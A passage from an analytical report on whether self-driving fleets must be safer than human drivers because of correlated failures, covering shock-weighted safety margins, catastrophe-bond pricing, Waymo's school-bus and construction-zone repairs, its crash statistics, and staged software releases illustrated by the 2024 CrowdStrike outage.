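3. The total cost is 2,900, an average of 1.45 per victim.
4. If human drivers hurt people only one at a time, their average cost is 1 per victim. Machines then do no worse than humans if they hurt at most 1/1.45 as many people over the same distance, so k must be at least 1.45.

In general, the requirement is

k ≥ (1 − b) + b × Sᵃ⁻¹

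The table gives the smallest acceptable k for other values. The column for a = 0.84 uses Rheinberger's estimate for road accidents.

| Share in shocks (b) | Shock size (S) | a = 0.84 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 10.99 |
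| 0.05 | 10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.45 | 5.95 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 2.53 | 50.95 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 2.80 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.80 | 20.80 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 7.12 | 200.80 |

With a = 1, the required margin is 1.00 however large the shocks are. With a = 1.2, it is only 1.60 even in the most pessimistic row. The very large margins all come from a = 2. A fleet with k = 8, roughly what Waymo reports for serious crashes in San Francisco, would satisfy all but four of the table's entries, provided that its measured harm already included a fair share of shocks, which may not be true of a short record without a shock.

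### A safer fleet can have a higher b

Holding b fixed is awkward because b is a share, so it rises when a company makes ordinary driving safer without making shocks rarer.

Human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths over the yearly mileage of the earlier fleet of 4,000 cars. Suppose the fleet's ordinary crashes cause an eighth as many, or about 0.34 a year. A shock that killed 100 people once a century would add an average of one death a year. Then b would be about 0.75 instead of 0.05, and the fleet's overall k would be about 2 instead of 8.

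It is easier to ask how often such a shock could happen before the fleet became worse than human drivers. Ordinary crashes leave room for shocks that cost as much as 2.36 separate deaths a year, which gives these limits:

| a | Cost of a shock with 100 deaths, in separate deaths | Most frequent acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Once in 42 years |
| 1.2 | 251 | Once in 106 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | Once in about 420 years |
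| 2 | 10,000 | Once in about 4,200 years |

Even for a neutral regulator, one such shock every 42 years would cancel the whole benefit of an otherwise excellent fleet.

The limits also show a weakness in using k to control shocks. If a = 1.5 and a shock with 100 deaths happens once a century, the shocks alone count as much as 10 separate deaths a year. That is more than the human total of 2.7, so no improvement in ordinary driving could make up for it. Yet a company's most obvious way to meet a stricter k is to reduce ordinary crashes, because those are the ones it can count.

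### Human accidents have several victims too

The formula assumes that human drivers never hurt more than one person at a time, but the average fatal crash in the US kills about 1.1 people. If one fatal crash in ten kills two people and the rest kill one, about 18 percent of road deaths happen in pairs. The average cost per victim of ordinary crashes, H, is then 1.03 at a = 1.2, 1.08 at a = 1.5 and 1.18 at a = 2.

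Ordinary robotaxi crashes can also kill two people. If they do so as often as human crashes, only the shock term changes:

k ≥ (1 − b) + b × Sᵃ⁻¹ ÷ H

For b = 0.05 and S = 100, the adjustment lowers the margin from 1.08 to 1.07 at a = 1.2, from 1.45 to 1.41 at a = 1.5, and from 5.95 to 5.18 at a = 2.

Pile-ups make even less difference. If 40 Americans a year, about 0.1 percent of road deaths, died in pile-ups that killed 10 people each, H would rise by less than 0.01 even at a = 2. Holidays and winter weather don't matter much either. If a regulator treated each day's national toll as a single event and squared it, the 14 percent calendar swing in human risk would raise the harm counted against human drivers by about 2 percent. Human errors are correlated, but they rarely hurt many people in one event, so correlation in the human baseline removes little of the extra margin.

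### When does the margin grow with the fleet?

A bad update can reach every car, so the number of people it hurts may grow in proportion to the fleet. If such a shock hurts 100 people when the fleet has 4,000 cars, it would then hurt 500 when the fleet has 20,000. Ordinary harm also grows fivefold, so b stays at 0.05.

| a | Minimum k with 4,000 cars | Minimum k with 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
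| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 5.95 | 25.95 |

The margin grows with the fleet only if a exceeds 1. At a = 0.84, it falls slightly, from 0.974 to 0.968. To a neutral regulator, a fleet five times as large causes five times the harm but also replaces five times as much human driving, so the comparison between the two stays the same.

For local triggers, S depends on how many of a company's cars drive in the same area, so growth does not always make shocks larger. If the company starts a service in Miami, a flooded junction in Phoenix will not trap more of its cars.

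Deliberate attacks are different because a larger fleet may also attract more of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models AI agents that share a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which companies build their products. If an attack costs the same whatever the number of agents, but its reward grows with that number, a larger fleet is a more attractive target. For robotaxis, shocks would then become more frequent as well as larger, and b would rise. The minimum k for a neutral regulator would still be 1, but it would be harder for the company to reach because its average harm per mile would be higher.

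### Do shocks have a fat tail?

If robotaxi losses had a fat tail, S could be far larger than anything yet seen. Kousky and Cooke classify how fat a tail is by how quickly the probability of a loss greater than x falls as x grows. If that probability falls in proportion to 1/x² or more slowly, the variance is infinite. If it falls in proportion to 1/x or more slowly, the average loss is infinite too, and the average of past losses keeps rising as more data arrive.

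The size of the fleet limits robotaxi losses, so their average and variance are finite. But with a limit of several thousand victims, most of the practical problem remains.

Suppose the number of victims in a shock ranges from 1 to 4,000, and the probability of at least x victims is close to 1/x until x nears the limit. About one shock in 444 would then have 400 or more victims, but those shocks would account for 28 percent of all victims. If an analyst had records of 100 shocks, there would be an 80 percent chance that none was that large. The average calculated from those records would probably be too low, and the analyst couldn't detect the error from the records alone.

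Kousky and Cooke suggest testing for very fat tails by adding up losses in random groups and checking whether the extremes become less pronounced. In US crop insurance data, groups of 10 were enough to thin the tail considerably. Flood claims still had a fat tail in groups of 50, even after the researchers adjusted for income growth. The test needs many events, but robotaxis have had two mass stoppages and a few small clusters.

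The available record suggests that a stoppage is unlikely to injure large numbers of people. Around 900 cars were in the areas or groups affected by the San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages, and neither has a confirmed injury. If the cars' risks had been independent, this would put the chance of an injury below about 1 in 300 per car, at 95 percent confidence. A similar stoppage of 4,000 cars would then injure at most about 13 people on average.

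That upper limit deserves little trust because it assumes independence, which is the assumption in dispute. Cars that stop in fast traffic or block an evacuation could hurt many more people than cars that stop on city streets. The record also omits any injuries that delayed ambulances caused but nobody has linked to the robotaxis. The record does show that the number of cars affected is a poor substitute for S, since a stoppage can involve hundreds of cars and still have an S of zero if S counts injuries.

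Fleet growth can also make the tail look fatter. When Kousky and Cooke plotted deaths from natural disasters by US county, the tail was very fat, but it was much thinner after they divided the deaths by population, because the largest tolls came from disasters that struck populous counties. A flaw that stops 10 percent of a fleet will stop 400 cars in today's fleet of 4,000 and 2,000 cars after the fleet has grown to 20,000, even if the software doesn't change. Engineers can use the share of cars affected to judge whether the software is getting worse, but a hospital needs to know how many people are affected.

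Automation could also make large losses a bigger share of insurance claims. Shannon, Jannusch and colleagues, in *Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Injury Loss Events*, describe scenarios in which losses above €100,000 rise from 5 percent of injury losses to between 10 and 40 percent, partly because automation prevents many minor collisions. If the number of minor claims fell by 80 percent and the number of large ones stayed the same, large claims would rise from 5 percent of the total to 21 percent. These scenarios concern individual collisions, so they provide no evidence of fleet-wide shocks.

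### How well can anyone measure b and S?

In *On the emerging risks of automation*, the reinsurer Swiss Re called predictions of how risky autonomous vehicles would be "speculative", partly because accident data were limited. Robotaxi companies have since driven enough miles to give useful estimates of ordinary crash rates, but they have not had enough shocks to estimate b or S. Nagaraj and Lee face the same problem with AI agents. All the numbers in their model are illustrative, and they call calibrating it to real data the central open problem.

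The size of a shock is especially hard to predict if failures can cause further failures, as they did in Waymo's queue for remote help. Suppose each failure causes an average of m others, each of those causes m more, and so on. For m below 1, the average total from one initial failure is

Total failures = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

If each failure causes m further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of 2 failures when m = 0.5, 10 when m = 0.9 and 100 when m = 0.99. An engineer who estimated m at 0.9 when it was really 0.99 would underestimate the total by a factor of ten. If m reached 1, failures could spread until no cars were left to fail. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar threshold for contagion between agents and show that the design of the fleet can shift it.

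### How one uncertain flaw fattens the tail

A fleet's losses are correlated whenever nobody knows whether the cars' shared software has a serious flaw, even if the cars do not affect one another.

In the hypothetical fleet of 4,000 cars, which averages 4 crashes a year, independent cars would have 20 or more crashes only about once in 100 million years. Now suppose there is a 99 percent chance that this year's software gives each car a 0.0005 probability of crashing, and a 1 percent chance that it has a flaw that raises the probability to 0.0505. The average is still 4 crashes, but if the software has the flaw, the expected number is about 202. The chance of 20 or more crashes is therefore about 1 percent, roughly a million times as high as with independent cars. The correlation between any two cars is about 0.025, even though one car's crash doesn't cause another's.

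If the flaw would cause crashes steadily, a company could soon rule it out. A fleet with 202 crashes a year averages almost four a week, so it would go a week without one only about 2 percent of the time. But if the flaw would cause crashes only after a rare trigger, millions of uneventful miles would barely change the probability that it exists.

In practice, nobody knows how bad the worst flaw would be either. Kousky and Cooke cite the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change, in which uncertainty about the damage is enough to produce a fat tail. The table below shows a simple version of a fat tail for the fleet. Each possible flaw causes ten times as many crashes as the one above it and is a tenth as likely. Every crash has one victim.

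| Cars that crash | Chance per year | Yearly cost if a = 1 | If a = 1.2 | If a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 400 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 160 |
| 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1,600 |

For a neutral regulator, each flaw contributes the same amount to average harm. If a = 2, the last row contributes 90 percent of the total cost. The required margin then depends almost entirely on whether the chance of the worst flaw is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or zero, and no driving record can show which is correct.

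The values of a that make the margin large also make it depend on the shocks that are hardest to measure, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive a large k from the formula.

### What do investors charge for correlated losses?

Insurers and investors have to price rare, correlated losses, so their prices may offer an outside check on k. Catastrophe bonds make those prices public. Investors lend money that they lose if a specified disaster happens, and in return they receive a yearly payment, called the spread, on top of ordinary interest. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss.

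Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) gives an average spread of 6.63 percent for bonds issued between April and June 2026, which is 2.29 times the expected loss of about 2.9 percent. Someone might conclude that correlated harm counts 2.29 times as much as ordinary harm and set k accordingly.

But the multiple was 4.82 in the same quarter of 2023 and 3.14 in 2025. Artemis attributes the fall to a softening reinsurance market. A regulator who had copied the multiple would have halved the safety margin in three years because reinsurance had become cheaper, even though crashes were no less harmful.

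Bonds that cover cyberattacks are the closest match to a flaw in shared software, and they cost more than property bonds. According to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, the insurer Beazley's latest bonds had multiples of 5.1 to 8.5, down from 10.5 to 11.3 for its 2024 bonds, while property bonds averaged 2.97 in 2025. The rating agency AM Best suggests that investors may be charging less for novelty, or that the companies now explain their risks better. Competition also matters, because ordinary reinsurance was available at lower prices, as an analyst at the modelling company CyberCube explains in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026).

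A multiple also depends heavily on how likely the loss is. Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, studied 115 bonds issued from 1998 to 2008 and found that this formula fitted prices well:

Spread = constant + multiplier × expected loss

They interpret the constant as the return investors require for tying up capital, which is higher when a loss would coincide with others in their portfolios. They think the multiplier reflects uncertainty about the expected loss. This is a conjecture, but the data are consistent with it. The constant was 3.33 percent for US wind bonds, about twice the 1.61 percent for European wind bonds, while the multipliers were almost the same, at 2.40 and 2.49. Investors already had a great deal of money at risk from American hurricanes.

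The table uses their combined formula to isolate the price of correlation. It compares wind bonds for "peak" risks, which dominate investors' portfolios, with bonds for risks that diversify those portfolios.

| Expected loss | Spread, peak risk | Spread, diversifying risk | Peak ÷ diversifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 1.67 |
| 2% | 8.2% | 5.8% | 1.41 |
| 5% | 15.1% | 12.7% | 1.19 |

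Correlation with the rest of the portfolio therefore raised the price by about 20 to 70 percent, much less than the raw multiples suggest. Even these ratios apply to a financial risk, which an investor can reduce by buying different bonds. Money set aside can pay compensation but cannot prevent a death, and Nagaraj and Lee likewise find no equivalent of a bank's capital for harm caused by AI agents.

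Insurers sometimes refuse to cover shared flaws at all. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers supply the foundation models for more than 80 percent of deployments. They advise insurers to exclude accumulated risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from a failure at one of those providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who similarly thinks insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but cannot easily price a failure that affects many customers at once.

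*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes that private insurers cover ordinary harm by AI agents, while a public or pooled scheme covers shocks that affect all of a provider's customers. It estimates the expected cost of a shock by multiplying its probability by the number of users and the average loss per user, so the cost grows with the number of users even if each user's own risk stays the same. Regulators can learn more from this proposal than from any multiple, because it treats ordinary failures and shocks as separate problems instead of combining them in one figure.

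### A failure target for the whole fleet

A regulator could also start from how many serious failures the public would tolerate and work backwards to a rate for each car. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, do this for a hypothetical fleet of one million vehicles that each drive for one hour a day. If the fleet may have about one catastrophic computing failure every 1,000 days, the calculation is

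1,000,000 vehicles × 1 hour a day × 1,000 days = 1 billion hours per failure

A target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is comparable to the failure rates that regulators permit in aircraft. At an average of 20 mph, a billion hours is 20 billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 270 deaths at the national rate. If every catastrophic failure killed one person and the fleet caused no other deaths, the target would correspond to k = 270, or 1/270 of the human death rate.

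That figure is far above most of the margins in the formula's table, but it comes from the size of the fleet and the choice of one failure every 1,000 days, not from correlation. The same choice would require k of about 7 for a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year, and about 37 for a fleet of 20,000 such cars.

A fixed limit on failures therefore makes the standard for each car stricter as the fleet grows, even if a = 1. This is hard to justify for ordinary crashes. If a fleet doubles, it replaces twice as much human driving, yet each car must become twice as safe to stay within the limit. If the regulator applied the limit to each company separately, companies could also avoid the stricter standard by dividing up their fleets. Ten companies with 100,000 vehicles each would be allowed ten times as many failures in total as one company with a million.

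The target makes more sense for shocks, since the number of bad updates a company sends out doesn't necessarily depend on how many cars receive them. But a regulator would have to define the target as a limit on shocks, because an average rate of one failure per billion hours allows a million-vehicle fleet either one failure every 1,000 days or 100 simultaneous failures every 274 years.

Nobody could confirm such a low rate by driving alone. A fleet of 4,000 cars covering 200 million miles a year at 20 mph would need 100 years to drive a billion hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that it met the target, it would have to drive for about 300 years without a catastrophic failure or any change to its software. Koopman and Wagner instead recommend separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions, so that engineers can apply established methods to the simpler ones.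 They also recommend introducing faults to test unusual situations more efficiently.

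## Does repairing every copy at once answer the argument?

Repairing every copy at once is a good answer to flaws that cause scattered accidents, provided the repair works. Some of Waymo's repairs have reached every car without ending the problem. Repairs also do little against a shock, which is usually over before anyone can make them.

Identical software spreads corrections as well as flaws. After one robotaxi makes a mistake, engineers can replay its recordings, change the program and send the new version to the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. American drivers have had decades of practice with the spring clock change, and fatal crashes still rise after it. Bauranov, in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, writes that fixes "propagate at the speed of software", far faster than airlines could ground hundreds of Boeing 737 MAXs.

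### Harm as a rate multiplied by time

A flaw that causes scattered failures does harm until somebody removes it, so

Total harm = harm per week × weeks to notice, diagnose and repair the flaw

The flaw that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses is a good example, because Waymo's filing with NHTSA gives dates for most of the steps.

| Step | Dates in 2025 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed update reaches most cars; first known violation | Mid-September to 22 September | About 7 |
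| Engineers find the cause and Waymo decides on an urgent repair | 22 September to 30 October | 38 |
| Waymo tests the repair | 30 October to 5 November | 6 |
| Waymo installs it in stages | 5 to 17 November | 12 |

Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, or about 18 million miles over nine weeks. Waymo linked 12 citations in that period to the flaw, which is about one every 1.5 million miles. At that rate, there would have been about 70 a year without a repair.

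The ability to update every car makes the repair possible, but most of the 63-day delay came before Waymo had anything to install. Installation took 12 days, and the average car probably waited about six. Instant installation would have prevented roughly one citation, whereas halving the 38 days before the decision would have prevented three or four.

A larger fleet encounters a flaw sooner. As an invented example, suppose a company notices a pattern after three events and then needs eight weeks to repair the flaw. If the flaw causes one event a week, there are 3 events before the company notices and 8 afterwards, or 11 in total. A fleet five times as large has five events a week, so there are 3 before the company notices and 40 afterwards, or 43 in total. The larger fleet has about four times as many events but drives five times as many miles, so it does slightly less harm per mile.

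If a bad update injures 40 people in one evening, repairing every copy comes too late for all of them. The repair can only prevent the same flaw from causing another shock. That is valuable if the trigger is something like a blackout, which will happen again, but it does not protect anyone from the next bad update, which will probably contain a different flaw.

A company can also limit the harm before it has a repair. On 19 May 2026, the day after seven of its cars entered a construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo restricted freeway driving. It did not finish installing new software until 29 June, according to its filing with NHTSA, but the restriction left the flaw far fewer chances to cause harm in the meantime.

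### Repairs that did not end the problem

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the school-bus repair, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the repair was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The number of incidents is not public, and a query is not a finding that the repair failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

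The repair could have greatly reduced the incident rate even if most incidents came after it, because the flaw was active for about nine weeks before the repair and nearly 51 weeks passed between the repair and the query. If almost all the earlier incidents fell within those nine weeks, the weekly rate could have dropped by 80 percent and most incidents would still have come after the repair.

Waymo's own defence makes such a large improvement less likely, at least in the months just after the repair. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports the company's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. If the violations stopped then, most of the incidents must have happened in the nine weeks before the repair and the roughly four months after it. If more than half came after the repair, the weekly rate in those four months must have been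 at least half the earlier rate. In that case, something other than the November repair may have ended the violations.

Austin's records show how many violations the citations missed and how long the problem lasted. The city's school district had documented 19 violations by 24 November 2025, according to an email from an NHTSA official (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By late January the total was 23, and a district spokesperson said that violations had continued after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). Wilson is very probably wrong to place all 19 after the update, because NHTSA sent its email only a week after Waymo finished installing it.

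At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the incident. The November repair addressed a software error that wrongly identified the car as blocking the bus, so it could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person.

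Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo can change its software and retrain its remote workers, but no one can correct those five drivers in the same way.

The construction-zone problem came back twice. After the Phoenix entries in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures, but the Bay Area entries followed in May. Waymo then changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow down when a car might be in one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

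Rivers reports 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days in the autumn. In the spring there were at least 13 construction-zone entries in 38 days. The repairs may still have had some effect, since the two filings describe the defect differently and Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. But much of the problem remained, and according to Paoletto, California's DMV concluded that the cars were a hazard despite Waymo's corrective actions.

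A high installation rate does not prove that a repair works. Tesla updated almost every car in its Autopilot recall, but NHTSA opened a query into the remedy after crashes in updated cars. The update added alerts and checks, and their success depended on how drivers responded.

Repairs also do not spread from one company to another. Eight months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier and tried to pull over. The barrier hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles, according to Bauranov. When one company's cars show a dangerous behaviour, Bauranov wants NHTSA to be able to order every other company to test for it and correct it, as the FAA can with airlines. This is also a drawback of having several suppliers, because each company applies what it learns from a crash only to its own cars.

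### Why a repair can be partial or add a new fault

An engineer can often fix conventional code by finding and correcting the faulty line, but a learned model's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings rather than from lines that can be corrected one by one. Engineers change those settings by training the model on more examples, but this can also change how it responds to scenes unrelated to the flaw. This happened with the network that Bloomfield and colleagues retrained, which got some cases wrong that it had previously got right, even though its overall accuracy rose.

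Testing cannot rule out a partial repair. Suppose new software correctly handles 200 construction zones chosen at random. At 95 percent confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. A fleet that drove through 1,000 such zones a week could then have about 15 failures in that time. If the engineers mostly tested layouts like the ones that had already caused trouble, the true failure rate could be even higher.

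The parts of a driving system also affect one another. The school-bus flaw appeared when an update changed the cars' predictions and an older feature responded wrongly to the new predictions. An engineer who tested only the predictions might have seen an improvement.

Some repairs replace one risk with another. Waymo's June update gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, which could make a car slower to avoid the others. A car that waits longer behind a school bus might sometimes block an ambulance.

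New faults add little to the total harm if they are uncommon. If each repair has a 20 percent chance of introducing a flaw as harmful as the one it removes, and engineers repair every new flaw in the same way, the expected total harm is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times the harm from the original flaw. A partial repair can be worse if nobody notices what remains. If the school-bus repair had removed only half the problem, the other half would have caused about 35 citations over the next year, nearly three times as many as before the repair.

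### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's average crash record is very good, whether or not particular repairs worked. The company compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same five areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Margin (k) | 95% interval for k |
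|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | About 183 | 5.6 | 4.8 to 6.5 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | About 80 | 5.5 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | About 3 | 19 | 6.6 to 94 |

The crash counts and margins follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates, to those counts. This calculation leaves out uncertainty in the human figures, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow. It also assumes that crashes are independent.

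The Waymo crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police reports for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, k for injury crashes would be about 3.8 instead of 5.6.

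The margin also depends on which human drivers the cars replace. For injury crashes it is about 10 in San Francisco and 2.9 in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate in San Francisco is 2.7 times as high.

This is Waymo's analysis of its own cars, but other studies also found reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that IIHS found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers in the same areas and years. That gives k = 3.1, though the category includes crashes without injuries. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries, which give k of about 8 and 12.5.

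Reductions for particular types of crash can be even larger. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles, found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. The human benchmark rate was therefore about 25 times Waymo's, with an interval from about 8 to 100 times.

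Jang used a language model to classify several companies' written reports of driverless-car crashes by type. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. Human drivers hit another vehicle about as often as they are hit.

However, part of the lower harm is due to empty cars rather than better driving. About half of the driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside to injure. In Jang's comparison, 28 percent of the driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66 percent of the crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap.

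The evidence on deaths is much weaker. According to Bauranov, Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by February 2026 and had been in crashes that killed two people. That is 1 death per 100 million miles, or k = 1.35 against the national figure used earlier. Because there were only two deaths, the 95 percent interval for k runs from about 0.4 to 11, so the true rate could be well above or below the human rate.

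A good average can also hide a repeated flaw. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that automation cuts US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. The margin would be 4, but few people would accept the result. Koopman would require a fleet to meet several conditions at once, including no unresolved safety defects and no substantially higher risk for any identifiable group. Repeated failures of one kind would then count against a company even if its average was excellent.

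### How the record compares with the calculated margins

A margin of 5.6 and the IIHS margin of 3.1 meet the same 39 of the 45 minimums calculated earlier for different shocks and degrees of aversion to large accidents. Five of the other six are for a regulator who squares the number of victims (a = 2).

This comparison flatters the fleet if its record has so far missed the shocks that the calculated margins allow for. One can instead ask how large a shock would have cancelled the benefit to date. Human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, 841 more than Waymo's cars had. If each of those crashes counts as one victim, a single shock of the following size would have brought the total harm up to the human level:

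| a | Shock size (S) that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 841 |
| 1.2 | About 274 |
| 1.5 | 89 |
| 2 | 29 |

A neutral regulator, who counts every victim equally, would still see a net benefit in the record after a disaster far larger than any robotaxi incident so far. But a regulator who squares the number of victims would consider the whole benefit lost after one event with 29 injuries.

The record does not show how likely such an event is. The 271 million miles are a large sample for ordinary crashes, because each trip is another chance for a car to misjudge a pedestrian or a gap in traffic. A bad update affects all the cars at once, so the relevant sample is the number of updates. Suppose a company has sent out 60 updates in five years and none has caused mass injuries. At 95 percent confidence, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 20 per update, or one such event every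 20 months. That limit is the same whether the cars drove 10 million miles or a billion. For blackouts, the relevant sample is the number of large blackouts, which is smaller still.

Koopman adds that any change to the software, the vehicles or the area of operation can make past miles less predictive. The human figures exclude freeways, for instance, so they are a poor guide to how Waymo compares with human drivers on the roads where its cars entered construction zones.

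Miles driven before an update still provide some evidence about safety after it, though. Waymo's injury crashes were 80 percent less frequent than human drivers' over its first 7.1 million driverless miles, and 82 percent less frequent over 271.3 million miles. The software changed many times in between, so updates do not seem to have made ordinary driving much worse on average.

A company can also detect a large decline in ordinary safety fairly quickly. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Analysts would need about 13 million miles with the new version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so this would take nearly four weeks, during which the update would cause about nine extra injury crashes. But if a flaw did harm only during a blackout or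 a flood, four weeks of normal driving would probably not reveal it.

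## Can staged software releases limit the damage from a bad update?

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small part of its fleet and expands the release only if no problem appears. This can greatly reduce the damage from a bad update if the fault appears soon and often, because the mistake reaches fewer cars. Staged releases do little against a fault with a rare trigger, such as a blackout, and they can delay urgent repairs. A stricter error standard instead lowers the permitted failure rate of every car.

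### How a staged release works

A robotaxi company with 4,488 cars, as many as Waymo's latest recalls covered, might proceed as follows:

1. It installs the update on a test group of 100 cars. Software engineers call this group a "canary", after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas.
2. Engineers monitor the group for a set time and compare it with cars that still run the old version.
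3. A stopping rule, which the company sets in advance, determines how many problems of each kind will halt the release.
4. If the group stays within those limits, the company widens the release to perhaps 1,000 cars and then to the whole fleet, with more monitoring at each stage.
5. If the group exceeds the limits at any stage, the company rolls the update back, which means restoring the previous version.

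It is hard to write a good rule for halting a release when the problem also occurs with sound software. Suppose cars normally brake for no reason once every 100,000 miles, and a bad update doubles that rate. In a trial of 300,000 miles, engineers should expect three such events with a good update and six with a bad one. If they halt the release at six or more, they will wrongly halt about 8 percent of good updates and let through about 45 percent of bad ones. A failure that never happens with sound software is much easier to catch, because a single event is enough to show that the update is bad.

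Crashes are too rare to be the only thing engineers monitor. Detecting a doubling of Waymo's injury crashes would take about 13 million miles, and 100 cars each driving 150 miles a day would need almost two and a half years to cover that distance. A test group is therefore useful mainly for detecting smaller problems, such as near misses, unnecessary stops and requests for remote help.

### The CrowdStrike failure

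CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, looks for signs of an attack on a computer. In July 2024, the company was staging some of its updates, but not new detection rules. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent out a file of these rules, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows computers.

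CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one of the new rules required Falcon to check a 21st value in a list of only 20. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list. Part of the program runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

Since version 7.11, released in February, Falcon had supplied only 20 of the 21 values that its rules could check. Tests missed the mismatch because every test rule accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never looked that value up. The first four sets of rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, caused no trouble for the same reason. CrowdStrike checked the July rules with a separate program before releasing them, but that program was built on the false assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values.

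CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how each version went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But none of this applied to the detection rules, which CrowdStrike treated as configuration data rather than code and sent out quickly to keep up with new threats. A customer who had stayed one version behind could still receive the faulty file.

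The flaw passed through a staged release in February because nothing triggered it. The trigger arrived 142 days later in a file that CrowdStrike did not stage. A small first stage in July would very probably have caught the problem, because computers that received the file crashed the next time Windows reported a common kind of message between programs. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

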